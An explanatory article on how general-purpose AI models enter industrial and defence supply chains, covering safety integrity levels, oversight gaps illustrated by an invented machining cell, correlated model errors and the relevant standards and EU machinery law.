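# General-purpose AI models in industrial and defence supply chains: safety assurance and responsibility

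## How general-purpose models reach factories and arms plants

A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, is an AI model trained on broad data that can be used for many tasks. The best-known kind are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Industrial firms have begun to build these models into their equipment, for example to draft the control program of a chemical plant or to let a worker change a machine's settings through a chat window. Most of these firms did not train the model they use. They pay for access to it, download it, or receive it inside another company's product. Several more companies may handle the finished system before it runs in a factory, a warehouse or an arms plant.

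Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a system's risk of injuring people or damaging property is acceptably low. Responsibility covers who must do that work and who is accountable when the system fails. Long before general-purpose models existed, industry had developed established methods for both, for control systems that engineers specified and programmed themselves. Laboratories develop general-purpose models without a particular machine in mind, and the models' behaviour comes from training data rather than a written specification.

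### From model developer to operator

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call an organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and they call the recipient downstream. Their map covers about 9,700 organisations, from chip makers and data-labelling firms upstream to end users downstream. A shorter stretch of this chain matters most for the safety of a machine.

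The supply chain begins with the model developer, which trains the model and releases it or sells access to it. A host or distributor brings it to customers. Some hosts are cloud companies that run the model on their own servers. Others are public repositories such as Hugging Face, which held over 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (2026), Melina Beykou's guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. A fine-tuner may then train the model further for a particular task on a smaller set of data, such as the service manuals for one make of lathe. The integrator builds the result into a machine, a production line or a software product for a customer. The machine builder makes the machine itself, and may never learn about the model if an integrator adds it years later. The operator, at the downstream end, is the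 firm or military unit that runs the finished system.

One company can play several of these roles. A large automation company might fine-tune a model, build it into its own controllers and run those controllers in its own plants. Data also flows back up the chain because, as Cen and colleagues point out, developers often use data from users to improve the next upstream model.

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents the chain as a directed graph in which each node is a model or a dataset, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first was used to make the second. The owner of a node usually knows which components went directly into it, and sometimes what went into those components, but rarely the whole graph. For example, an integrator that downloads a fine-tuned model from a repository knows the name of the account that posted it, but the original developer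 is two steps away and the training data three.

Defence work adds a chain of contracts. A defence ministry signs with a prime contractor, which buys parts and services from subcontractors, which have subcontractors of their own. A machine shop three tiers down has no contract with the ministry, so most of what the ministry can require of it comes through flow-down clauses, which are contract terms that the prime contractor must pass on to its suppliers. Who operates the model depends on where it runs. The operator is the subcontractor if the model helps run that subcontractor's weapon-parts plant, or a military unit if the model is part of a system that a contractor delivers to the ministry.

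### Paid access, downloaded weights and models inside products

An integrator gets a model by paying for access over a network, downloading the weights, or buying a product that already contains it. The route largely determines what the integrator can inspect and change, and whether it can keep the same version running so that earlier test results still apply.

With paid access, the model stays on servers owned by the developer or a host, and the integrator's software sends it requests over the internet. The integrator can study the answers and read the developer's published documentation, but it cannot inspect the model's internals. It can change the standing instructions sent with each request and the list of tools the model may call, and some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service. The integrator can keep using a fixed version only as long as the provider sells it, which is a constraint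 for machinery that stays in service for decades. Hopkins and colleagues observe that an upstream update can break a downstream product or make it behave unexpectedly, and that the downstream firm may be unable to undo the change itself. The firm then has to accept the new behaviour or find another supplier.

Downloading a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, gives the integrator far more control. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. The integrator can run the model on an offline computer in the factory, fine-tune it, test it for as long as it likes and leave it unchanged for ten years. But the integrator has to fetch any corrections itself, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

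Access to a model's weights makes inspection easier, but less than one might expect. The integrator can look at every number in the file but cannot readily tell from them what the model will do, and many developers release the weights without the training data. Fine-tuning makes a model's origins harder to trace. Hopkins and colleagues compare ordinary modular parts to Lego bricks, which keep their shape when joined, and fine-tuned models to a blended soup. Given only the finished model, an engineer cannot easily tell which earlier components went into it or which of them caused a fault, and this is a serious obstacle for anyone who later has to assign liability.

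The third route is through engineering software with a model built in. It is the easiest to overlook, because the buyer may not have set out to acquire a model. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes software at the automation company ABB that uses language models to turn written requirements into graphical control logic for plants such as refineries and steel mills. On an open dataset of 10 plant descriptions and 65 test cases, it produced 98.6% of the correct connections without human help, and ABB is integrating it into its commercial engineering tools. The model need not be present when the plant runs, but any mistakes it makes during design remain in the control logic if nobody catches them.

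What the buyer can inspect, change or freeze then depends on the vendor, and on the route by which the vendor itself obtained the model. A device that sends its questions to a cloud service has all the limits of paid access, and its owner may not know it. Nine government agencies from seven countries took up this problem in CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance that the NSA (2025), one of the nine, announced in December 2025. (CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, ASD's ACSC its Australian counterpart. Operational technology is the computing that monitors or controls physical equipment.) They warn that some industrial devices now contain AI that may need an internet connection to function. Operators, they advise, should negotiate for:

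- explicit details of the AI features in the contract, and a list of the product's software components;
- information on where the vendor hosts the models;
- notice if the vendor finds that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
- the ability to run on site without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud;
- control over switching AI features off.

The guidance is voluntary and assumes a buyer with some bargaining power, which Beykou doubts many have. In the RUSI commentary, she writes that end users may lack both the contractual leverage and the technical visibility to hold suppliers to account, while each supplier can reasonably point out that it is only one link in the chain. She gives no figures, but a small workshop seems unlikely to get a multinational to change its standard terms. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness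 and Risk Management*, propose a more modest aid, a classification of supply-chain entities so that people without much AI expertise can at least list what their systems depend on.

### Controllers, interlocks and safety levels

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that directly controls a machine. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes the loop in which it works. A sensor measures something, such as temperature. The controller compares the measurement with a target value, the set point, and calculates a correction, which an actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out. Workers watch the process and adjust the set points through a human-machine interface, traditionally a panel of buttons or a touch screen.

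Engineers often sort industrial computing into levels, with sensors and actuators at level 0, PLCs at level 1, the workers' screens at level 2 and business networks at levels 4 and 5. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that large language models typically belong at levels 4 and 5 and "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings. A chat window that writes to a PLC puts a language model at level 2.

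Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system responding correctly when a hazard arises. The International Electrotechnical Commission explains it in a basic guide to IEC 61508, the general standard on the subject (IEC, 2004). A sensor that switches off an electric motor before it overheats provides functional safety. Thicker insulation against the same heat provides passive safety, since nothing has to react. A safety function is a specific action a control system takes to prevent or limit a hazard.

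An interlock is a rule or device that prevents a machine from acting in an unsafe state. IEC gives the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover that workers lift for cleaning. A hazard analysis establishes what the safety function must do, which here is to cut power to the motor and brake the blade to a stop within one second when someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more. A risk assessment then establishes how reliably it must do so, in this case to safety integrity level (SIL) 2, based on how bad the injury could be and how often people lift the cover.

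SIL stands for safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 for how reliable a safety function must be. For functions that rarely have to act, the measure is the average probability that the function fails when called on. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, draws the line for this "low demand" mode at no more than one call a year. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from an industry group, gives the bands:

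| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to under 0.1 | over 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to under 0.01 | over 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to under 0.001 | over 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to under 0.0001 | over 10,000, up to 100,000 |

The risk-reduction factor is one divided by the probability of failure. In a worked example, the 61508 Association adds up the failure probabilities of the sensors, logic and valves in a pressure-protection system and gets a factor of 777, well inside SIL 2. A larger allowance for common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent parts at once, lowers the factor to 717. Also allowing for faults that periodic tests miss lowers it to 295. The hardware is the same in all three calculations, so much of the result depends on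 what the engineer assumes about independence and testing.

These calculations cover random hardware faults. Software does not wear out, and HSE explains that IEC 61508 sets out software development methods and life-cycle measures for each level. A guard door that workers open many times a day also falls outside the table because it counts as high demand. Engineers rate it by dangerous failures per hour.

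The ordinary control system affects safety even when it performs no safety function. HSE asks designers to keep protective systems sufficiently independent of it and to consider how often its failures will require them to act. Suppose a protective function fails once in every 200 times it is needed. If the controller lets the process drift out of bounds once every four years, protection fails about once in 800 years. If a change to the controller raises that to once a year, protection fails about once in 200 years, even with the same safety equipment.

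Conformity assessment is the check, by the manufacturer or an outside body, that a product meets legal safety requirements before sale. Under the EU's new machinery law, an outside body must carry out this check for six categories of machinery, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. The law's text on EUR-Lex includes software in its definition of a "safety component".

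### Oversight gaps, and an invented machining cell

An oversight gap is a hazard that no party has both the duty and the means to check. The duty may come from law or from a contract, and the means are access, information and skill. A gap can exist even when some parties have the duty and others have the means. For example, a machine's operator may owe a substantial duty to the people who work beside it but be unable to examine the model it uses, while the model's developer can examine it closely but owes those workers nothing. Negligence is different because someone had both the duty and the means to check and failed to do so.

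In this invented example, a machine shop in Ohio or Saxony makes pump housings for a civilian customer and artillery-shell bodies as a subcontractor to an arms manufacturer. Both jobs run on the same machining cell, a lathe and a loading robot behind a guard with an interlocked door. A PLC runs the cell, and a separate safety circuit cuts the power when the door opens. The company that built the cell assessed it for conformity six years ago.

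The shop hires an integrator with 12 employees to add a chat interface. The integrator downloads an open-weight model from a public repository and fine-tunes it on the cell's manuals, two years of alarm records and the shop's own machining notes, some of which concern the shell bodies. It installs the model on a computer beside the cell. A worker can now ask why the cell stopped, or request a lower clamping pressure for a batch of thin-walled housings, and the model reads or writes the corresponding values in the PLC. The integrator's list of values the model may write contains spindle speed, coolant flow and clamping pressure, but not the door interlock.

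*Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) describes a language model that receives a typed command and picks one of three predefined tools, which read or change a value on the machine through OPC UA, a common industrial communication standard. The model needed no fine-tuning, only login details and a list of the machine's parameters in its instructions. After trials with four parameters on a Siemens programmable logic controller, the developers moved the system to a spray-coating machine already in service.

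In the invented shop, the example hazard is a workpiece that comes loose. If the model misreads a request and sets the clamping pressure too low, the lathe can throw a heavy steel part at the guard even with the door shut and the interlock working. The model developer does not know that the cell exists. The machine builder assessed the cell before the model was added. The arms manufacturer measures the shell bodies when they arrive but has never asked how the shop sets its clamps. The integrator knows the most about how the model and the PLC fit together, and it can freeze the weights and test the interface for as long as its budget allows, but none of its 12 employees is a functional-safety engineer.

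## Theoretical arguments: why a model's safety tests do not cover the machine it controls

Before releasing a general-purpose model, a developer typically tests how well it answers questions, whether it would help someone make a weapon, and how easily users can get around its safeguards. None of these tests involves controlling a machine such as a lathe. Engineers and legal scholars have given several reasons why good results on them are weak evidence that a machine the model later controls will be safe, and why the firms in the supply chain between the developer and the machine may not do the missing checks. Most of this work is conceptual, so it is more useful for predicting where checks will be missing than how often.

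### Safety depends on the whole machine

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, separates safety from reliability. A component is reliable if it keeps meeting its specified requirements under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, and an accident can happen while every component meets its requirements. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed this way. Its legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so their program shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as specified. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident and points out that more reliable parts would not have prevented it.

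Whether a command is safe can depend entirely on the state of the rest of the plant. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a set of training slides, describes a chemical reactor in which it is hazardous for catalyst to enter while no water flows through the condenser, so opening the catalyst valve is safe only if the water valve is open. In the invented machining cell, a clamping pressure that suits a thin-walled pump housing may be far too low for a shell body. The model could write the same number in both cases, and a test that checked only the number would give the same result for both.

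McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, compare the safety work of model developers with traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product in the setting where people will use it. In their example of a humanoid robot, designers would limit the force it can apply in a care home, where people are frail and move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important control may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before maintenance staff approach. Safety engineers may aim for a rate of one unsafe failure per million operations or hours, while in some developers' evaluations, tens of percent of attempts to defeat a model's safeguards succeed. McDermid and colleagues do not conclude from this that the models are too dangerous to use, because the acceptable rate depends on what the model is connected to, which the evaluations largely leave out.

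Engineers sometimes assess a part before they know where it will be used. The car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, allows for a "safety element out of context", which a supplier analyses using stated assumptions about its use. A model developer could in principle do the same. McDermid and colleagues report that this is hard even for an electric motor, because the analyst has to work through all the possible arrangements, such as a motor on each front wheel and one on the rear axle, or a design that drives only the rear wheels. A language model that accepts any typed sentence has many more uses than a motor.

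Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI safety is not a model property* makes the general claim in its title and criticises companies, researchers and policymakers for assuming the opposite. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a published reply, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The reply seems right, and it is compatible with Leveson's point, since a developer's tests can inform a machine's safety analysis without replacing it.

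McDermid and colleagues suggest how this might work, using the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a plant with a list of prompts. For the clamping pressure, the prompts would produce questions like these:

- Omission: what if the model reports a new pressure but never writes it?
- Commission: what if it changes the pressure when nobody asked?
- Too much or too little: what if it confuses two units of pressure?
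- Other than: what if it writes the right number to the coolant setting?

If the developer's tests had shown that the model often confuses units, the team would know to spend time on the third question. McDermid and colleagues say that translating general findings about models into specific prompts is still a research problem.

The system-safety argument therefore shows that someone has to analyse and test the assembled cell, but not whether anyone will. A competent integrator might do it well.

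### The accountability horizon

A competent integrator may still lack the information it needs. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm cannot see along its own supply chain. Firms generally know whom they deal with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but may know nothing about the connections beyond that. Even when they can name the other companies, they know only part of what those companies did.

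Cobbe and colleagues argue that managing risk requires knowing how the developer built the model and where and why someone is using it. Developers cannot anticipate all their customers' changing uses. Customers know their own use but have little information about the model's training and testing, and no influence over either. In many cases, then, no firm knows or controls enough to assess the risks reliably, and Cobbe and colleagues doubt that laws based on risk management suit such supply chains at all.

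Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) come to a similar view in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* and give three reasons why a user may be unaware of a risk. A supplier may know about the risk and keep it confidential. The supplier may not know that it created the risk. Or the risk may come from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and appear only once the system is in use.

System prompts are standing instructions that firms attach to a user's request. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in a supply chain can add its own system prompt but can see only that one. Suppose a host's prompt asks for short answers, while an integrator's prompt asks the model to confirm the part number before changing a setting. If the host's prompt leads the model to skip the confirmation, the integrator will find nothing wrong with its own prompt and will be unable to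 see the host's.

Training data can have hidden connections of the same kind. Hopkins and colleagues point out that two datasets that look separate may overlap, which can make the finished model overconfident on the shared material. If the lathe's manual was already in the original training data, an integrator that tests the model on questions from the manual may get a misleadingly good result without knowing why.

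The horizon is probably less of an obstacle to machine safety than Cobbe and colleagues' general conclusion suggests. They concentrate on models sold as a service, which a customer cannot inspect or keep at a fixed version, whereas an integrator with downloaded weights can do both. Engineers also routinely test bought components without knowing how the supplier made them. But to do this they need a specification to test against and a range of inputs small enough to cover, and a chat window provides neither. If workers could only choose from a menu of 20 requests, not knowing the training data would matter much less, but most of the reason for using a language model would also be gone.

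### Harm as someone else's job

Access and information are of little use if nobody thinks the check is their job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people with AI expertise about their responsibility for possible harms. They recruited participants through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid recruitment services and referrals. Participants included employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, as well as four university researchers and seven open-source contributors. Some were system integrators. Most interviews lasted an hour, and Widder and Nafus wrote memos afterwards and met weekly to discuss the themes that emerged.

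The participants readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but almost always thought dealing with it was someone else's job, usually someone elsewhere in the supply chain. One compared the work to making equipment that makes pipe, which a buyer then turns into gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer who built machine-translation demonstrations thought the client who deploys the service was ultimately responsible. Further downstream, the technical lead at a company building virtual-reality services for defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with the users. A participant doing AI research for the military worried more about measurable bias in weapons than about whom the customers chose to point them at.

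Widder and Nafus trace this attitude largely to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that an engineer working on one part can ignore the details of the rest. An integrator who treats the PLC as a box that accepts numbers is following this practice. Because modularity is ordinary good practice, the problem is harder to fix than carelessness would be.

The study shows that this way of thinking exists in many kinds of organisation, but not how common it is, because the sample was small and not random. The interviews were also about "responsible AI", which includes bias, privacy and misuse. Machine builders may think differently, because they have formal safety duties that most of these engineers did not have. At least one team in the study did look beyond its own module, and removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection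 into face recognition.

In a larger study, Balayn and Yurrita (2025) interviewed 71 practitioners in language-model supply chains and found complicated trust relations between people, organisations and technical components. They warn of a related problem, that firms may trust each other more or less than is justified when they know little about the chain or when one side has much more power. An integrator might assume that a well-known developer has already dealt with the dangers, which would leave the same gap as assuming that the customer will deal with them.

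As a remedy, Widder and Nafus propose contractual obligations where one firm's work meets another's. They suggest that customers should routinely ask suppliers about a model's documentation and data, as buyers of physical goods already do. Cobbe and colleagues discuss requiring AI providers to learn about their customers' purposes, as banks must, but expect this to reveal only one or two steps of the supply chain. They also note that large providers typically offer non-negotiable terms.

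In the machining cell, the most useful contract would be between the shop and the integrator, who deal with each other directly. They could agree that the integrator tests every setting the model can write, on the real lathe, before handover. How much such a contract achieves depends on which of Reed and colleagues' three reasons applies. A disclosure clause can reveal only risks that a supplier already knows about. For risks that arise from interaction, the contract has to cover the cost of having someone who knows what to look for test the whole cell, but the 12-person integrator has no functional-safety engineer.

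### Errors that pass from one component to the next

Even careful checks at every firm can miss a fault that appears only when the parts run together. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) call it a cascade when components affect one another through a series of inputs and outputs. These components include prompts, filters, search tools, fine-tuning and users' saved preferences, and different firms may control them.

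The paper illustrates the idea with a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. The chatbot's server then passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a matching response. A remark about momentary stress has become a high-priority case with a formal report on file, although no component has obviously malfunctioned.

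Neumann and Singh surveyed how researchers evaluate language models and found two main approaches. Some researchers test the model itself on standard benchmarks, or vary one component, such as the system prompt, while mostly leaving the others unchanged. These tests miss effects that appear only when two or more components are combined. Other researchers test the finished application as a black box. They may notice a failure without learning which combination caused it, and they may never try the situations in which it happens.

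Suppose the integrator adds a search tool for the shop's machining notes, and a worker asks for "the usual pressure for the thin ones". The tool finds a note about a different housing, and the model converts the units correctly. A software filter then confirms that the value is within the cell's permitted range, which is wide because the cell makes many parts. The clamp closes too loosely. This would be a component interaction accident in Leveson's sense, because each component would have passed a test on its own.

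Black-box testing is still useful in a factory, because the shop mainly needs to know whether, for example, a clamp will hold. A few hundred realistic requests on the real machine would expose the common cascading failures. Rare ones are harder to find. Five components with four possible configurations each can combine in 1,024 ways, and different wordings of the request add more cases. Finding the cause of a failure afterwards is also difficult. Hopkins and colleagues showed, with formal results and experiments, that explanations of a prediction become less faithful as a chain of models gets longer and wider.

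Neumann and Singh offer a conceptual argument and ran no experiment. They also recognise that components can dampen or cancel each other's effects. A filter might catch most of the model's bad values, making the system safer than the model alone. The theory gives no reason to expect one outcome more often than the other.

A conventional safety function could limit the damage without anyone having to trace the cascade, by stopping the spindle whenever the clamping pressure falls below a minimum. Such protection can matter a great deal: software that contributed to fatal overdoses in the Therac-25 radiation-therapy machine caused none in the earlier Therac-20, which had hardware interlocks. For the cell, a safety function looks like the best answer to most of the arguments so far, because it works without anyone understanding the model. But someone still has to choose the minimum. A value low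 enough for thin-walled housings may be too low for shell bodies, so the safety function needs a reliable way to identify the part in the clamp. It also guards only against hazards that someone has thought of.

### Shared models and common-cause failure

Another possible safeguard is a second model that checks the first. It adds less protection the more often the two models make the same mistakes. For hardware, safety engineers calculate the effect of such shared failures with a simple method called the beta-factor model.

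Take a protective function with two channels, either of which is enough to prevent the accident. Let p be the probability that one channel fails when needed, and β the fraction of its failures that come from a cause shared with the other. The function fails if the shared cause occurs, with probability βp, or if both channels fail separately, with probability ((1−β)p)². The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is therefore approximately:

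PFD ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)²

With p = 0.01, so that each channel fails once in 100 demands, the results are:

| Shared fraction β | PFD | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 10,000 demands |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 925 demands |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 200 demands |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 demands |

The second channel improves protection a hundredfold if the two channels are fully independent, about ninefold if they share a tenth of their failures, and only twofold if they share half. Protection reaches the SIL 3 range in the first case and falls in SIL 2 in the other two. Sharing even 1% of failures roughly doubles the failure probability compared with full independence.

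The formula applies to models only by analogy because, like the SIL calculations, it covers only random hardware faults. The standards treat software errors as systematic, meaning that they are in the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. Two identical copies of a model, given the same request and set to answer without randomness, would make the same mistake every time, which corresponds to β = 1. Two different models have no single β, because they might fail independently on routine requests and together on an oddly worded one. A β for models does not belong in a SIL calculation, but the general principle still applies that a second check is worth much less if it shares the weaknesses of the first.

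McDermid and colleagues argue that two different models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, and that two fine-tuned versions of one base model may both inherit its faults. They are therefore sceptical of safety cases that rely on one AI model's assessment of another, unless the assessing model is a different one trained on different data.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap in errors across more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture tended to have more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. Buying the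 checking model from a second company therefore does not guarantee that its errors will be independent.

The 60% figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, so it can't be used as a β of 0.6, which depends on how often one model fails from a cause that also makes the other fail. Some agreement would also occur by chance on multiple-choice questions. The figure doesn't show how often two models would both approve a dangerous clamping pressure.

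Dependence between errors matters across factories as well as within one. If 1,000 shops use language models for the same job, and each has a 1% chance of a serious error in a given month, the expected number of errors is ten a month whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the monthly total will usually be between about 4 and 16. If all the shops use one model and fail only together, most months will have no errors, but in about one month in 100 all 1,000 shops will fail at once. A long run of months without errors would then be weak evidence of safety, and a shell manufacturer with several subcontractors could lose all of them in the same week.

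One advantage of a shared model is that the developer can correct a fault once for everyone. With 1,000 different models, each shop might have to discover the problem for itself. But only shops with paid access get the correction automatically, and an update can also introduce a new fault to all of them at once. Shops that downloaded the weights would have to repeat their tests on the new version. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains currently lack the modularity and redundancy that make failures easy to isolate and correct, but that people could design them differently. Releasing updates to a few plants first would be a modest start.

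### What theory alone cannot show

To estimate the danger at the machining cell, an engineer would need to know how often the model writes a wrong pressure in response to real requests, how often a filter or safety function stops it, and how often a second model would make the same mistake. The engineer cannot get these numbers from theory, or learn from it which firms carry out the checks that others assume they have made. Cen and colleagues describe empirical documentation of the relationships between organisations in AI supply chains as relatively underdeveloped.

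It is also unclear whether general-purpose models are less safe than older technology. Conventional control software also comes from long supply chains and is built in modules, and the Mars Polar Lander crashed while using it. General-purpose models plausibly increase the risk, because they accept almost any input and nobody can fully specify their behaviour. They might also reduce it, for instance by catching a mistake that a tired worker would have entered by hand. Finding out which effect is larger would require comparing the same machines, doing the same work, with and without a model.

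## What industrial safety rules require of an embedded model

Someone needs to analyse and test the finished machine, but standards and laws determine whether any firm is required to, and most of them predate general-purpose models. In Europe, a manufacturer has to assess a machine before selling it, and a regulation that applies from January 2027 deals expressly with machine learning. The United States has no equivalent check before sale and relies mainly on the employer's duty to protect workers. Both systems are demanding when a model performs a safety function, but much less so when it only changes a machine's ordinary settings, as the chat interface in the invented machining cell does.

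### How IEC 61508 expects engineers to develop software

Software faults are systematic, so they remain until someone changes the design or the way of working, and a probability of failure on demand is a poor measure of them. Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, therefore mainly sets requirements for how engineers work.

The team starts with written requirements, such as the 5 mm and one-second limits in IEC's example of a blade under a hinged cover. It derives a software architecture from them, then modules, then code. It then tests in the reverse order, checking each module against its design, the combined modules against the architecture, and the complete software against the original requirements. An assessor should be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the test that confirms it. Part 3 also grades techniques for each SIL, from "not recommended"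 to "highly recommended".

This is manageable for the blade because testers can lift the cover by 4, 5 and 6 mm, at several blade speeds and with a broken sensor wire, and a reviewer can read all the code.

A large language model fits badly at almost every stage. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, lists five problems with verifying AI systems, which might look like this in the machining cell:

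- No prior specification: nobody wrote down how the model should respond to "the usual pressure for the thin ones". It learned a response from examples.
- Behaviour that engineers cannot separate: the same weights handle alarms, coolant and clamping, so further training to correct one answer may change others.
- Limited test coverage: workers can phrase a request in more ways than anyone can try.
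- Unpredictability: engineers cannot work out the response to a new sentence without running the model.
- Drift: the shop's parts and vocabulary change over the years, even if the weights stay the same.

Freezing the weights helps with some of this, but it doesn't supply the missing specification or tests. ISO/IEC warn that a model that keeps learning in service gradually moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. A frozen model, set to answer without randomness, gives repeatable results, so old tests remain valid.

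Learned models are much easier to approve when scientists understand how the inputs determine the output. ISO/IEC consider it possible to show that such models meet functional safety requirements. A small model that estimates a motor's temperature from its current and speed might qualify. There is no comparable theory for a model that sets a clamping pressure from an English sentence.

ISO/IEC observe that the established functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 Part 3 comes close to forbidding one use, marking AI as "not recommended" for correcting faults at SIL 2 and above. That edition predates large language models, but an engineer who wanted to use one for this purpose would still have to justify the choice.

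### Three uses of AI in TR 5469

TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. It is an informative technical report and sets no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot claim to comply with it.

A camera system that recognises a person and stops a robot uses AI inside a safety function. In such a system, the model itself has to be reliable enough for the required safety integrity level (SIL), and all the difficulties of specifying and testing it apply. Where a developer cannot show compliance with existing standards directly, ISO/IEC propose that the developer select the properties that matter for the application, derive acceptance criteria from them and check those criteria at each of three stages.

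Putting a conventional safety function around the equipment looks far more practical when a language model is in control. The minimum-pressure stop discussed for the machining cell is an example, and ISO/IEC describe a similar arrangement in which a supervision function keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits. The engineer then has to prove that a pressure sensor and a relay are reliable, which can be done with established methods, and can leave the model out of the SIL calculation. The model still affects the overall risk, because the more often it sets a bad pressure, the more often the stop has to work. HSE makes the same point about ordinary controllers.

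ABB's Spec2Control, which drafts control logic from written requirements, is an example of AI used as a design tool, although a plant's ordinary control logic is not necessarily a safety function. IEC 61508 already has rules for software tools, and the strictest apply to tools whose output can end up in the running program, such as compilers. Unlike a compiler, which translates a language with an exact definition, a language model interprets ordinary prose. However, engineers can review and test the resulting logic just as they would a colleague's work, so the existing methods fit this use of AI best. The review needs to be thorough, because at Spec2Control's rate of 98.6% correct connections, a design that needed 1,000 connections would lack about 14.

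IEC 61508 ranks three ways to reduce risk: designing out the hazard, adding guards and protective devices, and informing users. ISO/IEC TR 5469 provides methods only for AI in protective devices. When a worker asks a chat model why a production cell has stopped and acts on the answer, the worker is relying on the model for information, the third of these, and the report has no method for assessing that use.

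### The successor standard and the new robot standard

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is a technical specification, so it can set requirements that an assessor can check. It has three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for the same three uses of AI, with verification added to the design-tool category. Firms are to use it with the existing functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance on the same subjects, and Part 3 gives examples. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series applies to all types of AI, covers machine learning in particular detail, and considers how security threats can affect safety.

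The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series was still unfinished in mid-2026. The comment period on the committee draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April. Reynolds & Moore (2026), a functional safety consultancy with a voting member in the working group, called TS 22440 a draft when it advertised a webinar for 30 June. The firm expects TS 22440 to become the first international standard written specifically for the functional safety of AI in industrial applications.

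*ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025) is a message to a mailing list of safety engineers from the head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, who is working on these rules. Kindermann expected that an engineer who had to defend using AI in a safety function today would be asked why they had taken the risk. One day, they might instead be asked why they had not used AI, if it would have prevented the accident. Kindermann also worried about developers who feed data into a system and cheer when it behaves nicely, and wanted them to adopt the basics of safety management, including control of requirements and versions and solid proof that the concept works.

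The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, is a full revision that replaced the 2011 edition. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, who build robots into applications and cells. The new edition specifies in more detail which safety functions a robot needs and how reliable each must be, includes the earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people, and adds cybersecurity where it affects safety. It relies on general control-system standards for the evidence of reliability, so a manufacturer that wanted a learned model to perform one of these functions would face the same difficulties as under IEC 61508.

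### The EU Machinery Regulation and "self-evolving" behaviour

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The law for machinery in Europe is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks. The regulation excludes weapons and machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". An ordinary lathe that also makes shell bodies seems to remain covered, but a purpose-built shell-filling line might not be.

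Most manufacturers may assess their own machines, but the European Parliament lists six categories that require outside assessment. Most of these involve familiar mechanical hazards, such as those of vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools. One covers safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is wholly or partly "self-evolving". Another covers machinery with such a system built in.

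The regulation's 38 definitions do not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that a manufacturer trained, tested and froze before sale.

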